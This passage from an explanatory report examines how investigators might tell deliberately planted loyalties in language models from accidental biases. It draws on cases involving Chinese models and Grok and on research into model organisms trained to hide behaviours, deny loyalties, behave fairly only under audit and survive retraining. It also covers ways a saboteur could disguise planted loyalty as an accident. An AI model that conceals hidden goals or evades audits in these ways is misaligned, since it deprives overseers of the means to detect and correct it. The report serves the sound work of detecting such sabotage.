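| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

This result is much better controlled than CrowdStrike's, and it leaves little doubt that the Chinese models treat China differently. But the US models also do this, though less, and no Chinese regulator supervises them. Some of the pattern can therefore arise without an order from Beijing. For instance, training data about arrests of Chinese activists might lead any model to treat a petition in Shanghai as dangerous for the person asking.

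Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organize people in support of the government, but only 41.7 percent of requests to criticize it. A model that simply favoured the government would help organize its supporters. The refusals look more like a restriction on organizing people, which matches research on what Chinese censors remove from social media. Liu and colleagues give three ways training could have produced refusals this broad, though their experiment cannot distinguish between them. Developers may have been overcautious because the rules are vague, the effects of safety training on other harms may have spread to politics, or the training text may have included a lot of state media.

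Averages by country are less reliable than comparisons within one model. The same team tested whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found an extra gap of 18.4 percentage points between the Chinese and US models. However, about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least as large. The gap also vanished when the researchers left out two permissive US models.

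In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a less visible kind of bias. They showed nine models politically sensitive pictures, or named the subjects in text, and counted answers that promoted the Chinese government's account. One such answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade. The seven Chinese models promoted that account in 12.9 percent of trials, and the two others, from France and the United States, did so in 4.0 percent. With so few models, the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

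The language of the question had a clearer effect. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the rate in every model, from 7.1 to 18.7 percent for the Chinese models and from 1.6 to 6.4 percent for the others. The increase in the other models is hard to attribute to a Chinese developer. A likely cause is that Chinese text contains more of the government's wording, and any model trained on that text picks up some of it.

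A developer's nationality comes with a legal system, a body of training text, a main language and a set of commercial pressures. If a defence ministry finds that a foreign planning model favours the developer's home state, it can compare the model with others from that state to see whether the behaviour is unusual. A typical bias can be explained without sabotage, though it could also conceal sabotage. A bias much stronger than in comparable models, or towards one particular ministry or general, would be a better reason to look for sabotage.

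### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

The second case concerns one person, Elon Musk. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for his views when they asked about controversial subjects. TechSpot quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who got the same result in a fresh chat with no custom instructions. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Decoder, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. It made similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

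Observers disagreed about the cause from the start. According to Gizmodo, TechCrunch suggested that xAI might have designed Grok to consider its founder's politics. Willison acknowledged that an instruction in the system prompt would be the simplest explanation, but did not think this was the cause. He suggested that Grok had "a weird sense of identity" and that the behaviour was probably unintended (Willison, 2025).

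xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, agreed with him. The company said that when someone asks Grok what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI made it, it then searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

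On this account, Grok treated its maker's wishes as its own. But the statement explains only the steps visible in the model's reasoning, not why Grok thought it should agree with its company, an assumption other chatbots do not generally make. One specialist, Kellogg, told reporters that the behaviour "seems baked into the core of Grok" and that he could not see how it had come about, according to Fast Company Middle East. Training could have produced the behaviour in several ways. Graders at xAI might have preferred answers that resembled Musk's, either on instructions or out of habit, or the model might have learned the idea from the many articles that treat Grok as Musk's mouthpiece.

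The computer scientist Talia Ringer offered an explanation that does not involve loyalty. She thought Grok interpreted "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leaders support, in which case it was looking up a fact about the company. The answers provide some support for this. Willison's copy answered "Israel" after reading Musk's posts, but Neowin's *If you ask Grok 4 about Israel vs Palestine* notes that other users got "Palestine" after a similar search. A model devoted to Musk's interests should have been more consistent, although randomness in its answers may account for some of the variation.

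People who suspected the behaviour was deliberate could point to a motive. VentureBeat reported that in June Musk had announced plans to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to train later models on the result. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Musk was trying to make the model conform to his own views. Even if Marcus was right, that would not show that anyone had carried out the plan in Grok 4, or had wanted the model to search for Musk's posts in full view of users.

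Testers could have helped to decide between these explanations by telling Grok in the system prompt that another company built it, then asking the same questions. If it started searching for that company's founder, the behaviour would come from a general tendency to consult its maker's views, as xAI and Ringer both suppose. If it kept searching for Musk, the behaviour would be tied to him specifically, although the prompt might also have failed to override what the model learned in training about who made it. Asking "What does the evidence suggest?" instead of "Who do you support?" would test Ringer's reading, because the first question isn't about anyone's opinion. Neither test could show whether xAI had deliberately rewarded agreement with Musk. To establish that, investigators would need the instructions to graders, the scored answers and copies of the model from different stages of training.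 The new line in the system prompt isn't evidence either way, because it could suppress a planted loyalty as easily as an accidental one.

### When someone changes the instructions

Two earlier incidents with Grok were easier to explain because the cause lay outside the model's weights. In May 2025, the version of Grok that replies to users on X began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and that this violated company policy. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders could later read the changes it made in July.

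The behaviour fits that account better than it fits an accident of training. It started suddenly in a model already in use and appeared in conversations unrelated to South Africa, as it would if someone had added a clumsily worded instruction. By contrast, the searches for Musk's views appeared with a new model and mainly when users asked for an opinion. Still, the public had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized. The company could have settled the technical cause by publishing the altered prompt and running the same weights with and without the change. To establish who was responsible, an outside investigator would need records of who edited the prompt, who could approve such edits, and what those people wrote to each other at the time.

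An incident in February 2025 came closer to this standard, because users found the instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that it told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction explicitly favoured two named people, so nobody had to infer the favouritism from statistics. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, believing that it would help. He said that Musk had not been involved and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

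The text showed what Grok had been told to do, and xAI admitted that an employee had written it deliberately. The public had only the company's account of whether the employee wanted to protect Musk, please a superior or fix what looked like a fault in the answers. Messages written before users discovered the line would be better evidence of its purpose than an explanation given afterwards.

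## What tests on the finished model can show

Unlike the outsiders who tested DeepSeek-R1 and Grok, the headquarters in the Harrow case fine-tuned its own model, so it should have the weights from before and after that training. Its investigators can question the model, change one detail of a request at a time, train copies further and examine the model's internal activity.

Investigators might look for five signs that a loyalty was planted: the model favours one principal but no comparable ones, conceals this, serves the principal competently, serves an obscure principal, or stays loyal through further training. A sign is evidence of sabotage only if it is more common in planted loyalties than in accidental ones. Researchers have planted loyalties in models to study them but have no collection of accidental ones, so part of the comparison rests on reasoning about how accidental loyalties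 arise.

### Favouring one principal and nobody comparable

A saboteur who wants more aircraft for Harrow has no reason to promote Calder's requests as well, so a planted loyalty should favour only Harrow. To measure this, investigators need matched controls, which are test cases that are identical except for one detail, here the name of the command making the request. Each of the reviewers' original 20 pairs instead contained two different requests that they had judged equal, so a mistake in their judgement could look like favouritism.

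Suppose investigators take 100 requests, print each under Harrow's name and again under Calder's, and have the model rank both versions against the same competitors. The model gives high priority to 71 of the requests under Harrow's name and 52 under Calder's. The two versions got different results for 29 requests, of which 24 got high priority only under Harrow's name and 5 only under Calder's. If the name made no difference, those 29 should split about evenly, and a split of at least 24 to 5 in Harrow's favour would occur by chance in about one of every 3,700 repeats of the test.

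A third version, naming an invented command, shows whether the model treats Harrow or Calder unusually. If the invented command does about as well as Calder, the model favours Harrow. If it does about as well as Harrow, the model is marking Calder down, and the investigators need to explain that rather than favouritism towards Harrow.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test detection methods. Their models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician, whom the paper does not name. As matched controls, they tried similar conversations about eight other politicians.

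| Model | Acted for its own politician | Acted for another politician |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.0% of 200 conversations | 1 of 100 |
| Medium | 69.5% of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Large | 70.0% of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Medium, less precisely trained | 77.0% of 200 | 19 of 100 |

The figure of 19 may be too high. Another language model did the scoring, and when the researchers checked ten of the wrong-politician cases it had flagged, three were errors. At that error rate, the true figure would be about 13. Most of the flagged cases involved politicians from the same camp as the principal. The less precisely trained model acted for one such politician in 9 of 17 conversations, and for the politician least similar to the principal in none of 11.

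A planted loyalty can be highly specific, but it can also spread to similar people, so favouritism that spreads may still have been planted. The result also affects the choice of controls. If investigators compare Harrow only with a medical command that has little in common with it, they may conclude that the model is loyal to Harrow specifically when it actually favours every command with a combat mission.

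An accidental loyalty can be as specific as a deliberate one. All 6,000 records in the Harrow case came from one command, so that was the only command training could link to high priority. Specificity would be more suspicious if the records had covered all four commands in similar numbers and on similar missions, because an accident would then be less likely to single out one of them.

### Loyal-looking answers from models that nobody made loyal

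Matched controls also guard against seeing a loyalty where there is none. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, an automated auditor played angry supporters of the politician, and people then read 20 conversations with each model. The small loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 8 conversations and the untrained model of the same size in 14, so an investigator who counted only the answers about this politician would have picked the untrained model as the loyal one. The untrained model may have gone along with whatever an insistent user wanted, in which case it would have encouraged supporters of other politicians too.

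Comparing politicians gave a clearer result. The researchers repeated the audit of the medium loyal model with the names of four other politicians, and the politician it was loyal to stood out on three of the four scoring scales. In a separate test with fixed questions, they detected the loyalty in 18 percent of answers about that politician and 4 to 8 percent of answers about the others. With 50 answers for each politician, the gap between 18 and 8 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors, so this second result is weak evidence on its own.

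Both tests relied on knowing which circumstances bring out the loyalty. When the automated auditor had the politician's name but not those circumstances, the right politician no longer stood out. So if matched controls show no favouritism, investigators may only have tested the wrong situation. For instance, the Harrow model might look fair in every test that leaves out Harrow's message header.

Testing every combination of principal and situation is practical only when there are few possible principals. With four commands, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, investigators would need 4,000 conversations. With 500 possible principals, they would need 500,000 and a way to score them all. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing the most plausible principals and situations first.

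### Concealment

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it has a hidden loyalty, but a saboteur who needs the loyalty to go unnoticed may have trained the model to deny it. In July 2026, an entrant in a weekend hackathon put the question to a model organism supplied by the organizers, and described the results in *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*. The model denied having any hidden loyalty. But when the entrant gave it business scenarios that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other's market power. This was one person's test of one model, so it illustrates the method but cannot show how reliable it is.

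A model's denial that it is loyal to a faction is weak evidence that the loyalty was designed, because an accidentally loyal model would probably deny it too. Developers train assistants to describe themselves as impartial, and a model may not have learned to describe its own tendency. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, neither the loyal models nor the untrained ones revealed a loyalty when asked directly without naming the politician. When the questions named the politician, the three loyal models in the table's first rows revealed their loyalty in 11 of 90 answers, while the untrained models never revealed one.

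An accurate admission therefore has some value as evidence, but models often respond to leading questions by inventing hidden objectives that nobody trained into them. Lamerton and Roger warned their scoring model about this, and it still flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, of which they could confirm only 71. If an investigator asks the Harrow model why it secretly serves Harrow, it may give a reason only because the question assumes there is one.

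*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied concealment on a larger scale. The team made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, half by a weaker method and half by a stronger one.

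Before they were trained to keep quiet, the models taught through documents frequently confessed, but most of those taught through examples did not do so reliably. Planning records that nobody has tampered with are also examples, so the Harrow model might not admit its favouritism even if it learned it by accident.

The model's explanations are no better as evidence. Suppose it always cites urgency when it ranks Harrow first, yet changes the ranking when investigators change only the name. The stated reason may be a cover story, or the model may be imitating the records it learned from, which include assessments that give Harrow priority and cite its urgency as the reason.

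Good behaviour that appears only under inspection would be more suspicious. Investigators could give the model the same requests with an added line announcing either routine work or an audit of fairness between commands. If the favouritism vanished under the audit line, the cause could still be accidental, since audit prompts may look less like Harrow's records than everyday prompts do. To check this, investigators could add other unfamiliar announcements in the same format, such as a software update or a minister's visit. If only the audit made the model fair, ordinary planning records would be a poor explanation, unless they included requests that Harrow wrote for its own inspectors. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues warn that models can sometimes detect a test without any announcement, so a model that seems fair in tests may still show favouritism in daily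 use.

### How often auditors find what is hidden

The tests so far assume that somebody already suspects Harrow. AuditBench tests the earlier step, in which an auditor has to find what is wrong with a model without a hint. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which could chat with the model and in most trials had one extra tool. The agent ended each trial with ten guesses, and the trial counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent examined each model 16 times with each tool.

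| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
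| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write up to a hundred varied prompts at a time. Without this help, the agent often didn't use the tool it was given. In two thirds of the trials where it could have the tested model continue plain text, it never did. Some tools were harmful. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

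The agent exposed the models' favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by having the models write the user's side of the conversation. Chatting alone rarely uncovered it, but with this method the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 trials on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because their training data was full of such users. The agent then asked similar questions as someone from a different AI company and saw that the models treated that user differently. If investigators tried this on the Harrow model, it would probably produce requests in Harrow's format whether a saboteur or a busy clerk had chosen the records.

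Tools that read the model's activations gave mixed results. On models taught through documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One model was hostile to AI regulation, which the agent identified in 1 of 16 trials by chatting and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which helped the agent choose what to ask about. Two tools that did not use the model's internals succeeded in 15 trials.

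The way a model was trained affected how often the agent found its behaviour more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of trials on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A failure to find a loyalty is therefore only modest evidence that a model has none, particularly if a capable saboteur may have worked on it. These rates cover all 14 behaviours, most of which have nothing to do with loyalty. The preference for Russia was among the six behaviours the team used to develop its tools, so the results for that behaviour may be too favourable.

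Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report a hidden loyalty in a clean model, or whether it could tell a planted loyalty from an accidental one.

The benchmark contains one real accident. While checking 11,060 records of the agent's work, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models went on writing after their answer was finished and made up the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the records they sampled, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was a bug that had put a user's message where the assistant's answer belonged in an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent. Someone who had only the finished models could easily have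 mistaken the fault for part of the planted behaviour, since it appeared in models that had been tampered with.

### Competent pursuit of the principal's interests

A model with the broadest kind of planted loyalty would choose for itself how to act on it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model whose hidden goal is always active, with no password to switch it on, and which plans for that goal using everything it understands about its situation. Such a model would find ways to help its principal that no training example had demonstrated, but this behaviour alone would not prove that someone had designed it.

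Investigators can test for this with cases in which putting Harrow's request first would not serve Harrow's interests. Suppose Harrow requests six aircraft but its only airfield is flooded, and the same aircraft could carry fuel to a Calder unit that protects Harrow's supply road. A model that merely links Harrow's name with high priority will rank Harrow's request first, while one that pursues Harrow's interests will send the aircraft to Calder. In another version, investigators state in the prompt that Harrow's commander now wants Calder to have priority. A model loyal to the commander should change its ranking, just as the loyal model in the animal welfare example would drop the cause if its principal did.

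A weak model may fail such tests whatever its loyalties, so investigators need a benchmark. They can get one by openly instructing the original model to serve Harrow and giving it the same tests. If the suspect model makes the same indirect choices without being told to serve Harrow, it is probably pursuing Harrow's interests. But if it makes them equally often for Calder when investigators swap the two commands' positions, it is just planning well.

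However, the model's competence depends mostly on its general ability, so it does not show where the loyalty came from. If training on Harrow's assessments gave the model the outlook of a Harrow staff officer, it could use everything it knows about logistics to help Harrow, even though nobody planned it.

A saboteur can also plant a loyalty badly. Lamerton and Roger's less precisely trained model showed its trained behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations in which the user expressed extreme views against the politician. They conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, regardless of whom the response helped. A real saboteur who made this mistake would have produced a model that sometimes worked against the principal it was meant to serve, and its inconsistent behaviour would look more like an accident than sabotage.

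### An obscure principal

A model needs training material about a person or group to develop a preference for them by accident. It can pick up a preference for Harrow from 6,000 records about Harrow, and Grok could have learned to associate itself with Elon Musk from countless articles. If the Harrow model instead favoured a fuel contractor whose name appeared in two of the records, it would be hard to see how innocent training had taught it to, whereas a saboteur could choose any principal, however little had been written about him.

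To apply this test, investigators need to know how often the principal appeared in the model's training data, since a person obscure to the public may appear there often. A major whom nobody outside Harrow has heard of might have signed 900 of the records. Investigators can easily count names in the fine-tuning data. Few organizations can search the pretraining data, but investigators can question the original model about the person. The best controls are people whose names appear about as often as the principal's and in the same kind of document. If the model favours every officer who signed many records, it has probably learned to give weight to signatures. If it favours only one of ten equally frequent signatories, investigators have a better reason to look for tampering.

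A model can still favour an obscure name by accident. The name may share word fragments with a prominent one, so that a preference for Harrow extends to a contractor called Harrowby. The model may also have acquired the preference from another model that helped write its training data, in which case the name need not appear in the records.

A wide search also flags obscure names by chance. If investigators test 500 names and flag any result that would occur by chance 1 percent of the time, they should expect to flag about five names even if the model favours nobody. Most of those names will belong to obscure people, because most people are obscure.

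Finding that a model favours a prominent person or group does little to rule out sabotage. Many of the people with a motive to plant a loyalty, such as heads of government and chief executives, are also the people who appear most often in training data.

### Resistance to retraining

A saboteur who expects the headquarters to keep updating its model has to make the loyalty survive those updates. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, often fades after training on a few good examples. If planted loyalties reliably persisted and accidental ones faded, further training would help tell them apart.

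Whether a behaviour survives further training does not reliably show whether it was planted or accidental. Accidental misconduct can also survive training on good data if it is tied to a cue, and a saboteur who alters the model after its last update has no need to make the loyalty durable. How long a behaviour lasts also depends on how many examples taught it and how similar the new training data are, so 6,000 innocent records might produce a more lasting behaviour than 200 forged ones.

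Investigators can measure how persistent the favouritism is by fine-tuning a copy of the model on fair records from all four commands and repeating the matched-control test at intervals, with and without possible cues such as Harrow's header. They can compare the favouritism with another habit the model learned from the records that seem to have caused it, such as using Harrow's abbreviations. Suppose that after 200 training steps the model has lost four fifths of its tendency to use the abbreviations, but the gap between Harrow and Calder has shrunk only from 19 points to 17. The favouritism may then also have had another source.

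That comparison can mislead if the new records contradict the abbreviations on every line but the favouritism only occasionally. A better benchmark would be two more copies of the original model, one in which the investigators plant a loyalty and one that they fine-tune on records they know to be authentic. Nobody has yet published such a comparison, so no known rate of fading separates sabotage from accident.

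### What the model's internals add

A test of behaviour can miss a loyalty that its prompts fail to bring out. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning may reveal what it learned even when the prompts have nothing to do with the subject. In its simplest form, investigators run the same n ordinary texts through both versions, record the activations a at one layer of the network, and average the differences:

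d = (1/n) Σ [a_after(xᵢ) − a_before(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is one of the texts. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that depend on a particular text, leaving the change that fine-tuning made everywhere. Investigators can check which words d makes more likely, or add d to the original model's activations and read what the model writes. If adding d makes the original model write about Harrow's airfields when given a soup recipe, then d reflects the subject of the fine-tuning.

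In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues had an AI agent make comparisons of this kind. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily read part of a model, so the method may work less well on behaviour that emerged more diffusely over long training. This limitation should matter less for the Harrow investigators, whose model had one narrow fine-tuning. But the records are all about Harrow, so the trace would point to Harrow whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

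The comparison also reveals changes that nobody intended. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their corrected models with the original, they found that the models sometimes invented facts, such as their own number of weights, and wandered off the subject. The team regards these as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning. A real saboteur's model would have similar side effects alongside the loyalty, and the activations would not show which change was intended.

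Kwon and colleagues propose a more specific target, which is whether the model gives one entity "special action-guiding status" compared with others. A model may represent Harrow in unusual detail just because its training data contained so much about Harrow. A detector trained to recognize that representation would then respond strongly even if the model treated Harrow fairly, so investigators have to show that the representation changes decisions.

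They could do so by leaving the text of a request alone and altering the model's activations. They would take the activations that encode the requester's name and replace them with the ones the model produces for another command. Let R(x, e) be the priority the model gives request x when its activations encode command e, and let n be an invented command. The effect of a command is then

Δ(e) = average over x of [R(x, e) − R(x, n)]

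If priorities run from 0 to 10 and Δ is 1.8 for Harrow but between −0.1 and 0.2 for the other three factions, Harrow's identity affects the model's decisions, while the other identities have almost no effect. Running the same test on the original model shows whether fine-tuning created the difference. A copy fine-tuned on facts about Harrow, without priorities, provides a further control. If Δ stays near zero in that copy, knowledge of Harrow is not enough to produce the effect.

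This test could be valuable when a model's stated reasons are all about urgency, because it would show that the name also influenced the model's behaviour. It could fail if the activations that encode the name are spread over many layers, since replacing some of them would leave the rest in place. Kwon and colleagues also caution that a narrow loyalty, built on a direct association between a trigger and an action, may leave less to find.

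If it succeeds, the investigators will know that fine-tuning taught the model to rank requests partly by whether they came from Harrow. They still won't know whether anyone intended this, because authentic and forged records can teach the same rule. Evidence from inside the model can indicate intent only indirectly, by showing something that innocent data would be unlikely to teach, such as a mechanism that suppresses the favouritism whenever the prompt mentions an audit.

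### A saboteur who imitates an accident

A careful saboteur who knows these marks can try to avoid them. He would choose a prominent principal, let the favouritism spread to similar commands, use no strange password, and make no effort to help the loyalty survive an update. Finding no marks of design would therefore not rule out sabotage.

This is a sound reason not to treat the absence of marks as proof of innocence. The marks are still useful, because most of these disguises make the sabotage weaker or easier to notice. Suppose four commands share 100 flights in proportion to the weight the model gives each. With equal weights, Harrow gets 25. If the model gives Harrow a weight of 1.5 and the others 1, Harrow gets 33. If the saboteur hides the favouritism by giving Calder 1.5 as well, Harrow gets only 30, which removes two fifths of the gain. A loyalty that fades easily may not outlast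 the next update, and one that is always active gives every reviewer a chance to notice it. Some saboteurs will accept these drawbacks, but others will be careless or will not know which tests the headquarters runs, and reviewers can still catch them by these marks.

A rival who planted a loyalty to Harrow in a model to ruin Harrow's commander would make it specific, secretive and hard to remove, so that it looked deliberate. Investigators could then correctly conclude that somebody had designed the loyalty but wrongly blame the commander.

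The saboteur can easily disguise his work by recommending only Harrow's authentic records and letting ordinary training do the rest. The model will then show the same marks as if its bias were accidental, so even better tests on the weights cannot expose him. To catch him, headquarters has to find out why he recommended those records.

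## What training records and retraining can show

The same training records produce the same weights whether a saboteur or an honest clerk chose them, so evidence about how the Harrow model's favouritism began has to come mostly from outside the model. Investigators could check whether the priorities in the 6,000 training records match Harrow's paper originals. Logs of the training run would show which files the program actually read, and when. The code history might contain a line that fed some records to the program three times, along with the account that added it. Approval forms would show who proposed using Harrow's archive and who agreed. Investigators can use this evidence only if headquarters kept it, and a log identifies an account, not necessarily the person who used it.

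### Searching the data for an explanation

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score answers during reinforcement learning in place of human graders, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, a reward model can favour answers that end by recommending a film. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was made and repeats the procedure, with some changes, on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

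Investigators learned little from questioning the models. When auditors had the original model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4 percent when they had it continue a text about the assistant in the third person. With the Llama version, both methods almost always failed after the researchers trained it not to confess. An automated interrogator also failed, even when it was given the secret in advance.

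The training files still contained the answer in plain words, because the first stage of training used documents describing 52 of the biases. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes AI agents that audit other models, reports that the keys to winning the same game were tools for reading the model's internals and semantic search of the training data. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. An agent that notices out-of-place film recommendations can search for texts about them and find a document that explains the bias.

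A search would probably help less in the Harrow case, where no document describes the favouritism. It might find every record in which Harrow received high priority, but there would be thousands, and most or all would be genuine. AuditBench can't show how much a search adds when the data contain only examples, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent tools for examining the models but not the training data.

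### The influence function

A search finds examples that look relevant. Data attribution estimates which examples actually changed the behaviour. Its classic tool is the influence function, which approximates what would happen if training gave one example slightly more importance, without training the model again:

influence of example m = dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, zₘ)

- zₘ is example m, and wₘ is its importance in the total training loss.
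- θ\* is the full set of the model's weights at the end of training.
- φ is a number that measures the behaviour. For the Harrow model, it could be how much more probable the model makes "high priority" when a request carries Harrow's name instead of Calder's.
- ∇φ(θ\*) is a list with one entry per weight, giving the change in φ when that weight rises slightly. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
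- ℓ(θ\*, zₘ) is the model's loss on example m, and ∇ℓ(θ\*, zₘ) is the matching list of how the loss changes with each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the total loss for each weight changes as every other weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example pushes the weights in some direction, the rest of the data limits how far they move, and the movement changes the behaviour. Suppose a model has a single weight, H is 4, and raising the weight by one unit would lower the loss on the example by 2 and raise φ by 0.3. The influence is −0.3 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.15, which is positive, so the example promotes favouritism. If H were 40, the other examples would hold the weight in place more firmly, and the influence would be only 0.015.

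This is much harder for a real model. With 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier. Influence scores are therefore estimates, and checking them requires retraining the model.

### Tracing misconduct to single examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this check for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to 44 test prompts were then misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and trained again, using 12 combinations of starting values and data order each time. The rate barely changed when they removed a fifth at random, fell to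 about 40 percent when they removed the most influential fifth, and rose to almost 55 percent when they removed the least influential fifth.

The ranking is therefore informative, but removing more than a thousand of the most influential examples eliminated only a small part of the misconduct. Many examples seem to have the same effect. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples, made the model roughly as misaligned as training on the whole set.

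The team also tested how well the scores separated bad advice from good in an even mixture of the two. The influence score ranked a bad example above a good one 92 percent of the time, and WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, almost always did. But removing examples by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them by WildGuard's scores, presumably because influence estimates an example's effect on the model rather than its harmfulness, which is what WildGuard estimates.

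An error rate like that matters when forged records are rare. Suppose 300 of Harrow's 6,000 records are forged. A score of about that quality might catch 75 percent of them while flagging 10 percent of the genuine ones. It would then flag 225 forged records and 570 genuine ones, so 72 percent of the flagged records would be genuine. Investigators could use the list to decide which paper originals to check, but not to accuse the clerk who filed a flagged record.

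Scores computed on one model may also be wrong for another. When Paulo and colleagues computed the scores twice for the same model with different random seeds, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. The Harrow investigators should therefore compute influence on the suspect model itself. The scores also don't show why an example matters. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by those qualities changed the model less than selecting by influence.

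### What attribution costs

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on 1,000 training examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the work of approximating the Hessian. The fastest alternative, a vector filter, took 57 seconds. It scores each training example by how far the model's activations on it point in a direction that represents a concept, such as an "evil" character. At the same speeds, Harrow's 6,000 records would take almost two hours with influence functions and about six minutes with the filter.

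The method that needs less computation worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed entirely when the data did not, as with a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics. It might also be of little use for Harrow, because all 6,000 records are about Harrow and a direction that represents Harrow would give them all high scores.

Vocabulary can skew the results of ordinary influence functions too. Kowal and colleagues tested them on a model's answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The most influential themes in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and dining. When the researchers measured influence on the "evil" direction instead of on that one answer, the themes included criminality and oppression. In the Harrow case, φ should therefore be an average over many pairs of requests that differ only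 in the command's name, so that the vocabulary of any one request matters less.

### A fault traced to its source

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault that arose during the ordinary training of OLMo 2, an earlier open model. This is the closest published case to an accident like Harrow's, although the fault had nothing to do with loyalty. The model refused harmful requests but complied with some if the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, it gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time. Before the last stage of training, it had almost never done so.

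That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each marked with the better answer. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the worse answer from those on the better one to get the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated the direction of the harmful change in the same way and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30. A method based on gradients (∇ℓ above) cost $320, and asking a language model to judge every pair cost $500.

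The entries near the top of the ranking included harmful requests for which the data marked compliance as better than refusal. The researchers then altered 30,000 pairs and retrained the model.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Chosen by the ranking | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.9% harmful | 6.7% harmful |
| "Better" and "worse" labels switched | 1.7% harmful | 5.0% harmful |

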